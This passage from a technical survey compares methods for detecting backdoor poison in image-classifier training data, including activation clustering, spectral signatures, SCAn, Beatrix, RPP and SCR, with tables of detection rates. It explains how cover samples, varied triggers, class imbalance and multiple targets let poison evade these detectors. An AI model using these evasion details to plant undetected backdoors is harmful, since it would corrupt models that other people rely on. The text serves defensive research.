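| 25.8% | 99% | 1.00 | 93% | 0.96 |
| 35.9% | 0% | 1.00 | 32% | 0.98 |
| 55% | 0% | 0.00 | – | – |

Each dirty-label figure is an average over ten attacks, one for each target digit. The first few non-zero rates are close to 10%, 40% and 80%, which suggests that the method caught nearly all the poison for some digits and none for the others. An average detection rate of 40% may therefore mean that the method caught nearly all the poison for four digits and none for the other six.

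The 40% detected at a poisoning rate of 9.6% is far below what Chen and colleagues reported at 10%. The two teams used different triggers and networks, and Chen and colleagues chose between clusters by reclassification. But the method of choosing clusters can't explain the whole gap, because an AUC of 0.76 means that the clusters themselves were often wrong. In Xiang and colleagues' test in the previous section, activation clustering also missed much of the poison, even with the right cluster chosen.

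### Too much poison for the size rule

At a poisoning rate of 35.9%, k-means separated the dirty-label poison almost perfectly, but the size rule caught none of it. The poisoned cluster was larger than the threshold, so the rule accepted both clusters as clean. Above 50%, the smaller cluster is the clean one, so changing the threshold can't help. Guo and colleagues found no single threshold that worked at every poisoning rate.

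A test on CIFAR-10 had the same problem. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, flagged the smaller cluster only if it held at most 35% of its class. The attack added a small square to images from other classes and gave them all the same target label:

| Poisoned share of the training set | Poisoned share of the target class | ASR | Detection rate | AUC of the spectral score |
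|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 91.7% | 91.6% | 0.93 |
| 5% | 33% | 96.5% | 96.0% | 0.81 |
| 10% | 50% | 97.2% | 0% | 0.55 |

At the highest poisoning rate, the method flagged none of the 50,000 images in any of five runs. The target class had about as many poisoned images as clean ones, so neither cluster was small enough to flag. The spectral score also failed, probably because so much poison had shifted the class mean. Raising the size limit to 50% would flag the smaller cluster in every clean class. Even with the 35% limit, the method flagged 3.0% and 3.5% of the images in two of five runs on clean data.

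Reclassification doesn't depend on the size of a cluster, so it might have recognised the poison at the highest rate. Tamang didn't use it.

### Density-based clustering and centroid analysis

Guo and colleagues at the University of Siena proposed replacing both k-means and the size rule with a method called CCA-UD. It needs a small clean reference set with images from every class.

CCA-UD first reduces each representation to two numbers with UMAP, which is designed to keep neighbouring points together. It then groups the resulting points with DBSCAN, which finds dense regions. A point with at least 20 points within a set distance (counting itself) is a core point, and core points within that distance of each other belong to the same cluster. The number of clusters depends on the data, so a clean class may form one cluster or several, and a small group of poisoned images can form its own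 if it is dense enough. CCA-UD treats any leftover isolated points as poison.

To test a cluster, the defender takes its mean representation and subtracts the mean representation of clean reference images in the same class. The difference, *β*, should contain the effect of the trigger if the cluster is poisoned, and very little otherwise. The defender adds *β* to the representations of reference images from the other classes and counts how many the network now assigns to the suspect class. If the share is above a threshold, the defender treats the whole cluster as poisoned. On CIFAR-10, the threshold chosen from clean data was 2%. The test doesn't use the cluster's size or require the poisoned images to have wrong labels.

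On MNIST, CCA-UD detected 91% of dirty-label poison when it made up 2.5% of the class, 99% at 5%, and at least 99.9% at higher poisoning rates, including 55%. It detected 95% to 99.7% of clean-label poison, though only three to five of the ten attacks at each poisoning rate had worked well enough to count. On CIFAR-10, it detected an average of 99.6% of the poison across three types of dirty-label attack, with a false positive rate of 0.2% in the target class. One of those attacks warped the images slightly instead of adding a pattern, and used cover samples.

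These detection rates are much higher than activation clustering achieved on the same attacks. But Guo and colleagues set the threshold on MNIST to allow 5% false positives, or about 3,000 clean images. When 2.5% of one class is poisoned, there are only about 150 poisoned images, so roughly one in 23 flagged images would be poisoned. The CIFAR-10 tests had far fewer false positives, but their lowest poisoning rate was 9.6% of the class.

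Chen and colleagues had also tried DBSCAN, and found k-means faster and more accurate. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Siena results, because they didn't reduce the data with UMAP first and tested only high poisoning rates, where k-means works well.

### Clustering heatmaps

Schulth, Berghoff and Neu (2022), in *Detecting Backdoor Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Heatmap Clustering*, also used k-means, but clustered heatmaps instead of activations. Each image's heatmap shows how much every pixel contributed to the network's classification. The calculation divides the output score for the class among the neurons of the previous layer, then repeats this layer by layer back to the pixels. On a poisoned image, the trigger should account for much of the heatmap.

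The trigger may be in a different place in each image, so comparing heatmaps pixel by pixel would work badly. Schulth and colleagues used the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which compares the distances between important pixels within each heatmap. Moving or rotating the whole pattern doesn't change those distances.

They tested both methods on German traffic signs with a three-by-three-pixel sticker. Each cell gives the detection rate, followed by the false positive rate within the target class:

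| Poisoned share of the class | Activation clustering, dirty-label | Heatmap clustering, dirty-label | Activation clustering, clean-label | Heatmap clustering, clean-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 90.8% / 3.3% | 99.9% / 0% | 97.2% / 0% | 98.7% / 0% |
| 15% | 99.3% / 27.5% | 100% / 0% | 89.2% / 0% | 96.7% / 0% |
| 10% | 96.2% / 13.8% | 92.9% / 0% | 89.7% / 0% | 98.2% / 0% |
| 5% | 20.7% / 40.1% | 90.8% / 0.1% | 84.2% / 0.1% | 96.3% / 0% |
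| 2% | 0% / 46.0% | 0% / 46.1% | 100% / 44.6% | 100% / 45.6% |

Heatmaps clearly helped at 5%, but neither method worked at 2%, where the dirty-label attack still succeeded every time. The 100% detection rates in the last row are misleading because k-means split the class roughly in half and all the clean-label poison happened to fall in the smaller half. Only about 4% of the flagged images were poisoned. In the dirty-label test, all the poison fell in the larger half.

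Schulth and colleagues' tests with fainter stickers don't fully support their conclusion that heatmap clustering consistently performs better. In one of these tests, at 33% poison, the attack still succeeded 78% of the time, and heatmap clustering found 74% of the poison while activation clustering found 90%. Heatmap clustering had fewer false positives, at 1% compared with 7%.

The heatmap method also takes far longer to run, and in the tests the defender was assumed to already know which class to examine. Schulth and colleagues suggest running activation clustering first and using heatmaps only on classes that look suspicious. That would save time, but heatmaps would not be run on any poisoned class that activation clustering missed.

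## Testing the assumption that poison stands apart

Spectral signatures and activation clustering both rely on latent separability, the assumption that the poisoned and clean samples of a class lie apart in a model's representations. The failures described so far involved too little poison, too much poison, or a trigger too faint to stand out. An attacker who knows about these detectors can also reduce the separation on purpose, mainly by adding cover samples, which carry the trigger but keep their correct labels.

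### How cover samples narrow the gap

Without cover samples, every training image with the trigger has the target label, say "bird", so the network can fit them all by responding strongly to the trigger and ignoring the rest of the picture. Cover samples are images with the trigger that have other labels, such as "cat" or "truck", and a network that always predicts "bird" when the trigger is present will get them wrong. To fit the whole training set, it has to use the trigger together with the rest of the picture. The trigger then contributes less to the representation, and the poisoned images end up closer to the clean birds.

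Even a modest reduction in the distance between poisoned and clean examples makes detection much harder. The poison's contribution to the spread of its class is proportional to the square of that distance, so halving the distance cuts the contribution to a quarter.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, demonstrated the effect with an attack called TaCT, whose trigger works only on images from one source class. Cover samples from other classes train the network not to respond to the trigger in those classes. The team trained 1,376 models on German traffic signs poisoned this way and as many on signs poisoned without cover samples, then used activation clustering to find the poisoned classes. Without cover samples, the method caught 95% of the poisoned classes with no false alarms. Against TaCT, a threshold loose enough to catch 95% also flagged 77.5% of the clean classes.

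### SCAn and the variation that classes share

Tang and colleagues responded with a detector called SCAn, which treats each representation *r* as the sum of two parts:

*r* = *μ* + *e*.

Here *μ* is the identity of the class, which all its images share, and *e* is the variation between images, such as lighting or camera angle. SCAn assumes that this variation follows the same distribution in every class, so the defender can estimate that distribution from a clean reference set and apply it to any suspect class.

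For each class, SCAn compares two explanations. Either the class has one identity plus the usual variation, or it has two identities, as it would if it contained real speed-limit signs and poisoned stop signs. The score adds up, over all images in the class, how much better the second explanation fits:

*J* = Σ [(*r* − *μ*)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*r* − *μ*) − (*r* − *μ*ⱼ)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*r* − *μ*ⱼ)],

where *S* describes the usual variation in each direction and *μ*ⱼ is the identity of the group that contains *r*. Because of *S*⁻¹, a distance counts for more in a direction where clean images hardly vary.

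This helps with the ten-image class on which both spectral signatures and k-means failed. The clean images there were spread widely from left to right, and the two poisoned ones lay a little above them. If the defender knows how much the clean images vary, separating the poison gives a *J* of about 53, while splitting off the three clean images at the left end gives 11. K-means produces the wrong split because it treats all directions alike.

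SCAn then compares each class's score with the median over all classes and flags any class far above it. Using 1,000 clean images, it caught 95% of the classes poisoned by TaCT on traffic signs and flagged 0.15% of the clean ones. It still worked when 17% of the reference images were poisoned. But with a reference set equal to 1% of the training data, it began to miss poisoned classes once the attacker used eight triggers with different targets.

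### Qi and colleagues' test of latent separability

SCAn's success against TaCT suggested that cover samples hide the gap from simple clustering without removing it. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (2022, published at ICLR 2023), Qi, Xie and colleagues tested whether an attacker who controls only part of the training data could narrow the gap further. Their two attacks, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, use cover samples and also vary the trigger.

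They compared these with six existing attacks on CIFAR-10. Each attack had 150 poisoned images, which is 0.3% of the training set and about 3% of the target class. The last four columns give detection rates, averaged over three runs:

| Attack | Cover samples | ASR without a defence | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (small patch) | No | 99.9% | 98.0% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
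| Blend (faint overlay) | No | 89.0% | 53.8% | 0% | 0% | 96.4% |
| ISSBA (trigger differs per image) | No | 95.3% | 63.5% | 0% | 91.8% | 100% |
| Dynamic (trigger differs per image) | No | 97.5% | 87.8% | 30.6% | 62.9% | 99.8% |
| Clean-label | No | 93.6% | 94.4% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 100% |
| TaCT | Yes | 96.5% | 62.9% | 33.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Adap-Blend | Yes | 76.5% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% | 6.9% |
| Adap-Patch | Yes | 97.5% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

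SPECTRE, which rescales the representations before it looks for outliers, caught at least 96% of the poison in all six existing attacks but at most 7% in the two new ones, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch. After Qi and colleagues removed the images it flagged and retrained the model, Adap-Blend still succeeded 69% of the time and Adap-Patch 95%. Spectral signatures caught 10% to 13% of the new poison, but the method removes about 4.5% of all images regardless of what they contain, so it did only two or three times better than deleting the same number at random.

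Activation clustering's 0% detection rates are weaker evidence against latent separability, because the method also did badly on most of the older attacks. By the rough estimate in the previous section, poison that makes up 3% of a class has to lie about 4.8*σ* away to form its own cluster. When Qi and colleagues doubled the poison to 300 images, activation clustering's detection rate on Blend rose from 0% to 85%. Its averages near one third, and SCAn's near two thirds, suggest that these detectors caught nearly everything in some runs and nothing in others.

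SPECTRE's results may exaggerate how well the new poison blends in. SPECTRE removes images only from the class it ranks as most suspicious, and here it removed 225. Removing that many at random from the class containing the poison would have caught about 4% of it, but SPECTRE caught none, which suggests that it picked the wrong class. When Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, gave SPECTRE the right class, it caught 83% of the Adap-Blend poison, though their test had over three times as many poisoned images.

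Qi and colleagues also found that some of the gap between clean and poisoned representations remained. It showed up when they used the true labels, which a defender wouldn't have, to draw the best straight boundary between the two groups. Attackers who control the training process have made the groups indistinguishable, but Qi and colleagues leave open whether an attacker can do this through the data alone.

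Making poisoned samples harder to separate from clean ones also weakens the attack. As Qi and colleagues added cover samples to Adap-Blend, SPECTRE's detection rate fell from 67% to zero, but the attack success rate also fell, from 89% to 57%. Using much more poison to compensate made both attacks considerably easier to detect.

The results varied with the data and the network. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, SPECTRE again caught all the poison in two ordinary attacks and none in the new ones. On German traffic signs, it missed all the poison in three of four older attacks. Two of those three had no cover samples, so cover samples can't explain why it failed on them. On CIFAR-10 with a VGG network, spectral signatures caught 59% of the Adap-Blend poison and 53% of the Adap-Patch poison. A defender might catch more by running the detector on several types of network, though SPECTRE and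 SCAn found nothing with VGG either.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) had already shown, in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, that an attacker who takes outlier-deleting filters into account can choose poison that passes them and still damages the model. They studied indiscriminate poisoning, not backdoors, but in both cases a detector's score against attacks that weren't designed to evade it is an optimistic estimate of how well it will do against an attacker who knows about it.

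### Beatrix and correlations inside an image

SCAn looks for two groups with different means. In *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) object that the means may hardly differ when every poisoned image has its own trigger. They also tested SCAn's assumption that representations follow a normal distribution, and about 60% of the features they examined failed the test.

The Beatrix detector uses correlations between the channels in a layer of an image network. Each channel records where in the picture a certain pattern appears. For every pair of channels, Beatrix multiplies their values at each position and adds up the products. These sums form a table called a Gram matrix.

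Suppose a layer has two channels with two positions each. In a clean image, both channels respond at the first position, with values (2, 0) and (2, 0), so the sum of their products across positions is 4. In a poisoned image, the second channel responds at the other position, so the values are (2, 0) and (0, 2) and the sum is 0. Each channel's average is 1 in both images, so a test based on these averages would miss the change.

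Beatrix also raises the values to higher powers before multiplying, which gives more weight to strong responses. The defender uses clean images of the same class to find the median of each entry in the resulting tables and the typical distance from that median. An image's score measures how far its entries fall outside a wide band around those medians. The defender can set the cut-off so that, for example, 95% of clean images pass.

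Ma and colleagues report that their detector, Beatrix, reached an F1 of 91.1% on triggers that differ from image to image, compared with 36.9% for the best earlier method. They designed Beatrix to check inputs to a finished model, so this figure doesn't directly measure how well it screens training data, although later researchers also use it for that. The main tests used 30 clean images per class. Beatrix could still identify the poisoned class with eight per class, or when up to five of the 30 were poisoned.

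### Confusion Training and ASSET

The detectors so far examine a normally trained model. Another approach is to change the training so that poisoned and clean samples behave differently. Qi, Xie and several of the same colleagues proposed one such method, Confusion Training, in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022).

The defender gives the images in a clean reference set wrong labels that keep changing, and trains a model on them together with the suspect data. These labels contradict the normal link between an image's content and its label, so the model has difficulty fitting the clean images in the suspect data. The reference set doesn't contain the trigger, so it doesn't contradict the link between the trigger and the target label. The defender then treats the suspect samples whose labels the model still predicts as probable poison.

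Qi and colleagues describe the method as quite robust to attacks designed to evade it. In principle, cover samples should make it less reliable, because they also contradict the connection between trigger and label. Yang and colleagues' results for Adap-Blend are erratic, with a detection rate of 0% on CIFAR-10 and 98.6% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

*ASSET* (2023) instead trains a model to lower its error on a clean reference set and raise it on the suspect set. The two effects largely cancel for clean images in the suspect set, because these resemble the reference images. Poisoned images have no counterpart in the reference set, so their error rises and the defender can pick them out. The tests covered four dirty-label and three clean-label attacks, one of which poisoned only 0.05% of the data.

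Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, compare what these detectors require and where they fail. They were proposing a rival detector, so they had a reason to stress the weaknesses of the others. The last column gives their view:

| Detector | Sign of poison | What the defender needs | Reported weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAn | A class with two identities | A model trained on the suspect data; clean images (1,000 in the main comparison) | Triggers that differ between images |
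| Beatrix | Unusual correlations between channels | A model trained on the suspect data; about 30 clean images per class | Narcissus, a clean-label attack |
| Confusion Training | Labels the model still fits after scrambling | Clean images; control over training | Narcissus |
| ASSET | High error after training towards opposite goals | Clean images; control over training | Triggers that work on only one source class; many false alarms when there is no poison |

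The verdict on SCAn is too harsh for at least some cases. In Qi and colleagues' test, SCAn caught 63% and 92% of the poison in the two attacks whose triggers differ between images. Still, all four detectors need images that somebody has verified as clean. SCAn and Beatrix tolerate some mistakes in that verification, which matters because professional annotators missed most of the poison with unchanged labels in the trial described earlier.

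### When a backdoor looks like a natural feature

A clean reference set gives the defender information that isn't in the suspect data. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue that every detector needs either outside information like this or an assumption, because a trigger can look exactly like a natural feature.

In one experiment, researchers pasted hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats and left the labels unchanged. The altered pictures were plausible, since a cat could wear a hat, but a model trained on them became more likely to answer "cat" when a hat was added to a picture of something else. The same researchers also found that adding a small tennis ball to a picture was enough to make an ImageNet model answer "tennis ball", even though nobody had altered its training data. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022)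 describes similar cases, including a patch that worked on a normally trained model and was about a fifth of the size of a planted trigger.

Khaddaj and colleagues object to treating poison as outliers by default. The theory of outlier removal usually requires a known distribution for the clean data, and nobody has formally described how photographs are distributed. Aleksander Mądry co-wrote both this paper and the one on spectral signatures. The two are compatible because the minimum distance that the guarantee for spectral signatures requires is itself an assumption about the attack and the data.

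Suppose a training set has 5,000 photographs of horses, and 40 of them come from a riding school where every horse wears a blue tag. The model may learn to associate blue tags with the label "horse". If an attacker had instead edited the same tags into 40 ordinary horse photographs, the resulting training set could be identical to the first, so any detector that examines only the data would have to give the same result for both.

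A clean reference set wouldn't reliably help a detector distinguish the harmless tag from a planted trigger. If the defender picks 30 horse photographs at random from the harmless collection, there is about a 21% chance that at least one shows a tag. In the other 79% of cases, the tag is missing from the reference set, just as a planted trigger would be, so a detector may flag the riding school's pictures.

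Whether that is a mistake depends on what the defender wants. A defender worried that a blue tag could fool the model might be glad to remove those pictures, whoever took them. But the riding school would be wrongly accused, and the model might lose its only examples of horses in a certain setting. Records of where the pictures came from could help by showing whether someone had edited the files.

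The argument is less worrying for dirty-label attacks. If the 40 pictures showed trucks with blue tags, labelled as horses, the defender could find them by making the very reasonable assumption that labels should match their pictures. With clean-label poison the labels do match, so the defender has to assume something more specific.

### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. To define strength, let *g*(*k*) be the average margin by which a model favours the right label on images with a certain feature, after training on exactly *k* other images that have it. For a triggered image, the "right" label here is the one in the training set. The strength of the feature at *k* is

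*s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*),

which is how much one more example helps. If a backdoor has *p* poisoned images and each model trains on a random share *α* of the data, the assumption is that

*s*(*αp*) for the trigger ≥ *δ* + *s*(*αp*) for any other feature found in *p* images,

where *δ* is some positive margin. An effective backdoor has to be strong at some point, because the model goes from not knowing the trigger to obeying it over the course of *p* examples. If another feature were stronger, an attacker could use that feature as a better trigger, so Khaddaj and colleagues see no reason for a detector to prefer the planted one.

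The resulting detector has four steps:

1. Train a large number of models on random subsets of the data, usually half of it, and record each model's margin on every image.
2. For each image, fit a linear formula that predicts its margin from the list of images a model trained on. The weights in the formula estimate how much each training image helps with that image.
3. Search for groups of images that help each other unusually strongly, as images with the same trigger should. An exact search would take too long, so run a quick approximate one 1,000 times for each of several group sizes.
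4. Score each image by how often it appears in these groups, remove the highest-scoring 10%, and train a new model.

The method doesn't need a clean reference set or use the model's representations. But it requires a huge amount of computation, since Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small networks for each of their eight experiments on CIFAR-10.

They judged the detector by the retrained model's accuracy on test images with the trigger, where a low figure means that the backdoor still works. They compared it with several earlier methods, including ISPL, which assumes that training on poisoned samples doesn't improve accuracy on clean ones:

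| Attack and poisoning rate | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | ISPL | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dirty-label, 1.5% | 19.9% | 19.7% | 31.0% | 20.2% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
| 2. Dirty-label, 5% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 13.6% | – | 85.8% | 83.1% |
| 3. Dirty-label, 1.5% | 49.6% | 48.9% | 78.2% | 45.3% | 85.6% | 84.1% |
| 4. Dirty-label, 5% | 10.7% | 10.8% | 13.3% | – | 85.2% | 83.7% |
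| 5. Clean-label, 1.5% | 75.6% | 82.8% | 85.4% | 80.7% | 85.9% | 83.7% |
| 6. Clean-label, 5% | 41.9% | 51.1% | 85.6% | 51.2% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| 7. Simpler clean-label, 5% | 71.7% | 73.3% | 82.7% | 77.0% | 82.3% | 84.0% |
| 8. Simpler clean-label, 10% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 71.9% | 52.3% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

With the new detector, accuracy on triggered images was within one percentage point of accuracy on clean images in every experiment. No other method was as consistent. ISPL did slightly better in the first six experiments but much worse in the last. The new detector also removed many clean images, and accuracy on clean test images fell by roughly 1.5 to 3.5 points.

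Khaddaj and colleagues report how well the scores ranked poisoned images above clean ones, but they don't give detection rates. The AUC was 0.74 in the third experiment, 0.80 in the fourth and between 0.91 and 0.96 in six others. If the method had been given the group to look for, the AUC would have been about 0.98 in both the third and fourth, so much of the loss there comes from the approximate search.

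The assumption failed at first in the second experiment. There was so much poison that models trained on half the data learned the trigger completely, so one more poisoned image made no difference and the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30% of the data instead of 50% fixed this. But Khaddaj and colleagues noticed the problem because they knew which images were poisoned. A real defender would have to try several subset sizes without knowing which one had worked.

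The detector also doesn't check whether a dataset contains any poison. It would still remove 10% of the training set if it were run on the clean horse photographs, starting with the images with the strongest natural features, and the blue tag could well be one of those features.

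## Detectors compared on the same attacks, 2025 and 2026

Detection rates from different papers are hard to compare because each team chooses its own attacks, poisoning rates and networks. Two papers from 2026 reduce this problem by running many detectors on the same poisoned datasets. In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues tested 12 older defences on 10 attacks and proposed a detector, also called RPP. Yang and colleagues tested 8 older detectors on 12 attacks and proposed one called SCR. Each new detector did best overall in its own team's tests.

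### Detection rates by attack

The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with classes of equal size. Each cell gives the detection rate followed by the false positive rate, both in percent. The only older detector that both teams tested was Confusion Training, which trains a model on scrambled labels to expose the poison. The poisoning rates apply to the SCR tests. Lin and colleagues don't state theirs for these results, but they report that every attack succeeded more than 90% of the time.

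| Attack and trigger | Spectral signatures (RPP tests) | Activation clustering (RPP tests) | Confusion Training (RPP tests) | RPP | Poisoning rate (SCR tests) | Confusion Training (SCR tests) | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dirty-label** | | | | | | | |
| BadNets: small patch | 93.1 / 5.6 | 97.8 / 2.8 | 93.9 / 8.7 | 98.5 / 5.9 | 1% | 95.2 / 4.0 | 98.2 / 1.0 |
| Blend: faint overlay | 91.8 / 4.9 | 96.4 / 5.7 | 95.2 / 6.3 | 98.8 / 6.1 | 1% | 100 / 1.0 | 100 / 1.1 |
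| Trojan: patch that excites chosen neurons | 60.2 / 10.7 | 73.6 / 16.0 | 88.9 / 5.0 | 92.3 / 9.6 | – | – | – |
| ISSBA: faint pattern, different in each image | 45.5 / 4.2 | 51.2 / 7.0 | 95.2 / 11.0 | 94.6 / 7.7 | 5% | 98.2 / 1.9 | 100 / 1.4 |
| WaNet: slight warping | 59.6 / 8.8 | 23.1 / 10.6 | 92.6 / 9.5 | 93.7 / 6.5 | 5% | 96.8 / 3.2 | 99.9 / 1.4 |
| Adap-Blend: overlay with cover samples | 83.6 / 8.2 | 88.0 / 9.3 | 86.7 / 6.5 | 89.0 / 10.4 | 1% | 0 / 5.6 | 98.6 / 3.6 |
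| Adap-Patch: patches with cover samples | 85.9 / 6.7 | 91.7 / 6.6 | 84.0 / 4.3 | 92.2 / 6.0 | – | – | – |
| BPP: coarser colours | – | – | – | – | 1% | 0 / 1.6 | 100 / 0.6 |
| FTrojan: altered image frequencies | – | – | – | – | 5% | 100 / 0.9 | 100 / 2.1 |
| TaCT: works on one source class | – | – | – | – | 2% | 82.7 / 5.0 | 99.8 / 5.9 |
| **Clean-label** | | | | | | | |
| SIG: wave pattern | 61.0 / 20.1 | 78.9 / 10.4 | 92.0 / 19.6 | 98.5 / 3.2 | 1% | 99.4 / 3.3 | 100 / 1.7 |
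| Sleeper Agent: trigger absent from the training images | 61.3 / 5.1 | 45.6 / 17.9 | 82.1 / 11.2 | 95.0 / 16.2 | – | – | – |
| Narcissus: pattern typical of the target class | 12.1 / 8.5 | 9.3 / 26.7 | 22.1 / 17.5 | 96.1 / 19.6 | – | – | – |
| LC: image made harder to recognise | – | – | – | – | 1% | 100 / 1.0 | 100 / 1.5 |
| BAAT: changed attribute of the object | – | – | – | – | 1% | 100 / 4.9 | 100 / 2.4 |
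| COMBAT: pattern from a trained generator | – | – | – | – | 5% | 90.8 / 1.7 | 100 / 0.7 |

Spectral signatures caught 93.1% of the BadNets poison but only 12.1% of the Narcissus poison. The method also flagged 8.5% of the clean images in the Narcissus test, so it did little better than picking images at random. Activation clustering did worse than random, flagging 26.7% of the clean images and 9.3% of the poisoned ones. When Gao and colleagues used Narcissus on CIFAR-10, 25 poisoned images out of 50,000 were enough for an attack success rate of 98%.

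### How RPP uses noise

RPP relies on triggers being robust. If someone adds random noise to a triggered image, the trigger usually still determines the network's answer, while the answer for a clean image is more likely to change. The method has four steps:

1. Train a preliminary model on the suspect data.
2. Add random noise to each image *J* times (three times in the main tests), and measure how much the model's probabilities change.
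3. Do the same for *n* images known to be clean.
4. Flag every suspect image whose score is as low as the lowest few per cent of the clean scores.

The score in step 2 is

Δ*P*(*x*) = (1/*J*) Σⱼ maxₖ |*p*ₖ(*x*) − *p*ₖ(*x* + *ε*ⱼ)|,

where *p*ₖ is the probability the model gives to class *k* and *ε*ⱼ is the noise. Suppose the model is 98% sure that a triggered picture shows a bird, and still 97%, 95% and 96% sure after three doses of noise. If no other class changes by more, the score is the average of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.02, which is 0.02. A clean bird picture might go from 98% to 60%, 35% and 70%, for a score of 0.43.

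The defender chooses a target false positive rate *α*. With *α* = 5% and 100 clean images, RPP flags anything that scores no higher than the sixth-lowest clean image. In theory, the false positive rate should then average at most

*α* + 1/(*n* + 1) ≈ 6%.

The rate was above 6% for seven of the ten attacks in the table, and above 16% for Sleeper Agent and Narcissus. An unlucky choice of 100 clean images explains only some of this, since chance should push the rate above about 10% only one time in 20. A more likely reason is that the theory treats the clean images being inspected and the reference images as interchangeable. The preliminary model has trained only on the inspected images, and networks tend to be more confident about images they trained on. When Lin and colleagues drew both groups from 1,000 images they had set aside, the rate stayed between 4.0% and 5.5%.

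Lin and colleagues also describe RPP as "certified", meaning that it is mathematically guaranteed to detect triggers above a certain size. The proof as written doesn't establish this, because it assumes that an image scores below the threshold and derives a minimum trigger size from that. A guarantee would have to start from the trigger size and show that the score must fall below the threshold. The detection rates in the table are measurements and don't depend on the proof.

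RPP also needs a preliminary model that has learned the backdoor. In a BadNets test, its detection rate was 88.1% after 20 training passes over the data and 98.5% after 100. An attacker can try to weaken the effect that RPP measures by using a fainter trigger. Lin and colleagues tested this with 10% of the data poisoned to keep the attack working. RPP still caught 99.7% of the poison on balanced data, but its false positive rate rose to 15.9%. They did not consider attacks with several triggers or several target classes.

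### Unequal classes

Much real data has classes of unequal size, unlike most benchmark datasets. To test the effect of this imbalance, Lin and colleagues kept one CIFAR-10 class at its full 5,000 images and shrank the other nine. At an imbalance ratio (largest class size divided by smallest) of 200, those nine have 25 images each. In the dirty-label attacks, the attacker relabels images from the small classes as the large class.

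These are the average detection rates over the ten attacks:

| Detector | Equal classes | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 100 | Ratio of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 65% | 43% | 24% | 5% |
| Activation clustering | 66% | 37% | 15% | 0.1% |
| Confusion Training | 83% | 75% | 4% | 0% |
| ASSET | 82% | 62% | 8% | 5% |
| IBD-PSC | 91% | 87% | 63% | 43% |
| RPP | 95% | 91% | 71% | 59% |

IBD-PSC, which amplifies some of a network's weights and checks whether its predictions change, came closest to RPP on this measure. RPP's average false positive rate rose from 9% with equal classes to 13% at the two highest ratios.

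Class imbalance also helps the attacker, because the network is already biased towards the largest class. On MNIST, at the most extreme ratio, 18 poisoned images were enough for an attack success rate above 95%.

Lin and colleagues attribute the drop in detection to the methods' reliance on statistics for a whole class or dataset, which the largest class dominates. But some of the drop may come from poison being rarer in the target class. With equal classes, a poisoning rate of 0.3% on CIFAR-10 comes to about 3% of the target class. At a ratio of 200, the same rate gives only about 16 poisoned images alongside 5,000 clean ones, or 0.3% of the class. By the rough estimate given earlier for activation clustering, the poison would then have to lie about 15*σ* from the clean images to form its own cluster, instead of about 5*σ*. The results don't show how much of the drop this explains, because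 the tables give no poisoning rates.

Detectors may work better when class imbalance is less extreme. Lin and colleagues tried RPP on ten species from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs whose classes differ naturally in size. It caught 75% to 87% of the poison in six attacks, with false positive rates of 11% to 24%. Gao and colleagues tested their own detector, TellTale, on German traffic signs with 250 to 2,250 images per class. It caught 99.2% of the poison with 0.2% false positives, though they tried only one attack.

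### How SCR reconstructs an image from clean references

SCR asks how much of an image's representation the defender can explain using clean images of the same class. It needs a model trained on the suspect data and a clean reference set, with 30 images per class in the main tests. For a suspect image with representation *h*, it finds the mixture of clean representations *h*ⱼ that comes closest. The weights *α*ⱼ minimise

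‖*h* − Σ *α*ⱼ*h*ⱼ‖² + *λ*‖*α*‖²,

and they can't be negative and must add up to 1. The term with *λ* discourages SCR from relying on only a few references. Subtracting the best mixture from *h* leaves a residual *r*, the part that the clean images don't explain.

The ten-image class on which spectral signatures and k-means both failed shows why this helps. Its clean images have a first number of −10, 0 or 10 and a second number between 1 and 3, and its two poisoned images lie at (−1, 7) and (1, 7). Suppose the defender has clean references at (−10, 1), (−10, 3), (10, 1) and (10, 3), and sets *λ* to zero. Mixtures of these can match every clean image exactly, so all the clean residuals are zero. The closest mixtures to the poisoned images are (−1, 3) and (1, 3), so both poisoned residuals are (0, 4). The residuals no longer contain the large natural variation in the first number, and both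 poisoned images differ from the clean ones in the same way.

Real residuals aren't this neat, because 30 images can't represent everything in a class. SCR therefore doesn't treat a large residual as suspicious in itself. It looks for a shift that many images share:

1. For each class, fit a mixture of two groups to the residuals, one centred on zero and one centred on an unknown shift *u*.
2. Compare the length of *u* across classes, and mark a class as suspicious if its shift is far above the median.
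3. In each suspicious class, score every image by how far its residual extends in the direction of *u*.
4. Flag images that score well above the clean references of that class.

Scoring by the size of the residual alone cut the average detection rate from 99.7% to 70.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 99.9% to 16.0% on CIFAR-100. Replacing the fitted mixture with the single closest reference image cut the rate to 18.1% on CIFAR-10 and to zero on the other two datasets.

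### One target class and many lost images

Step 2 assumes that the attacker targets one class, which then stands out from the others. An attack that poisoned every class could get past it. For example, Chen and colleagues' MNIST attack labelled marked digits as the next digit, so all ten classes contained poison and none would necessarily look unusual. Yang and colleagues leave attacks with several targets to later work.

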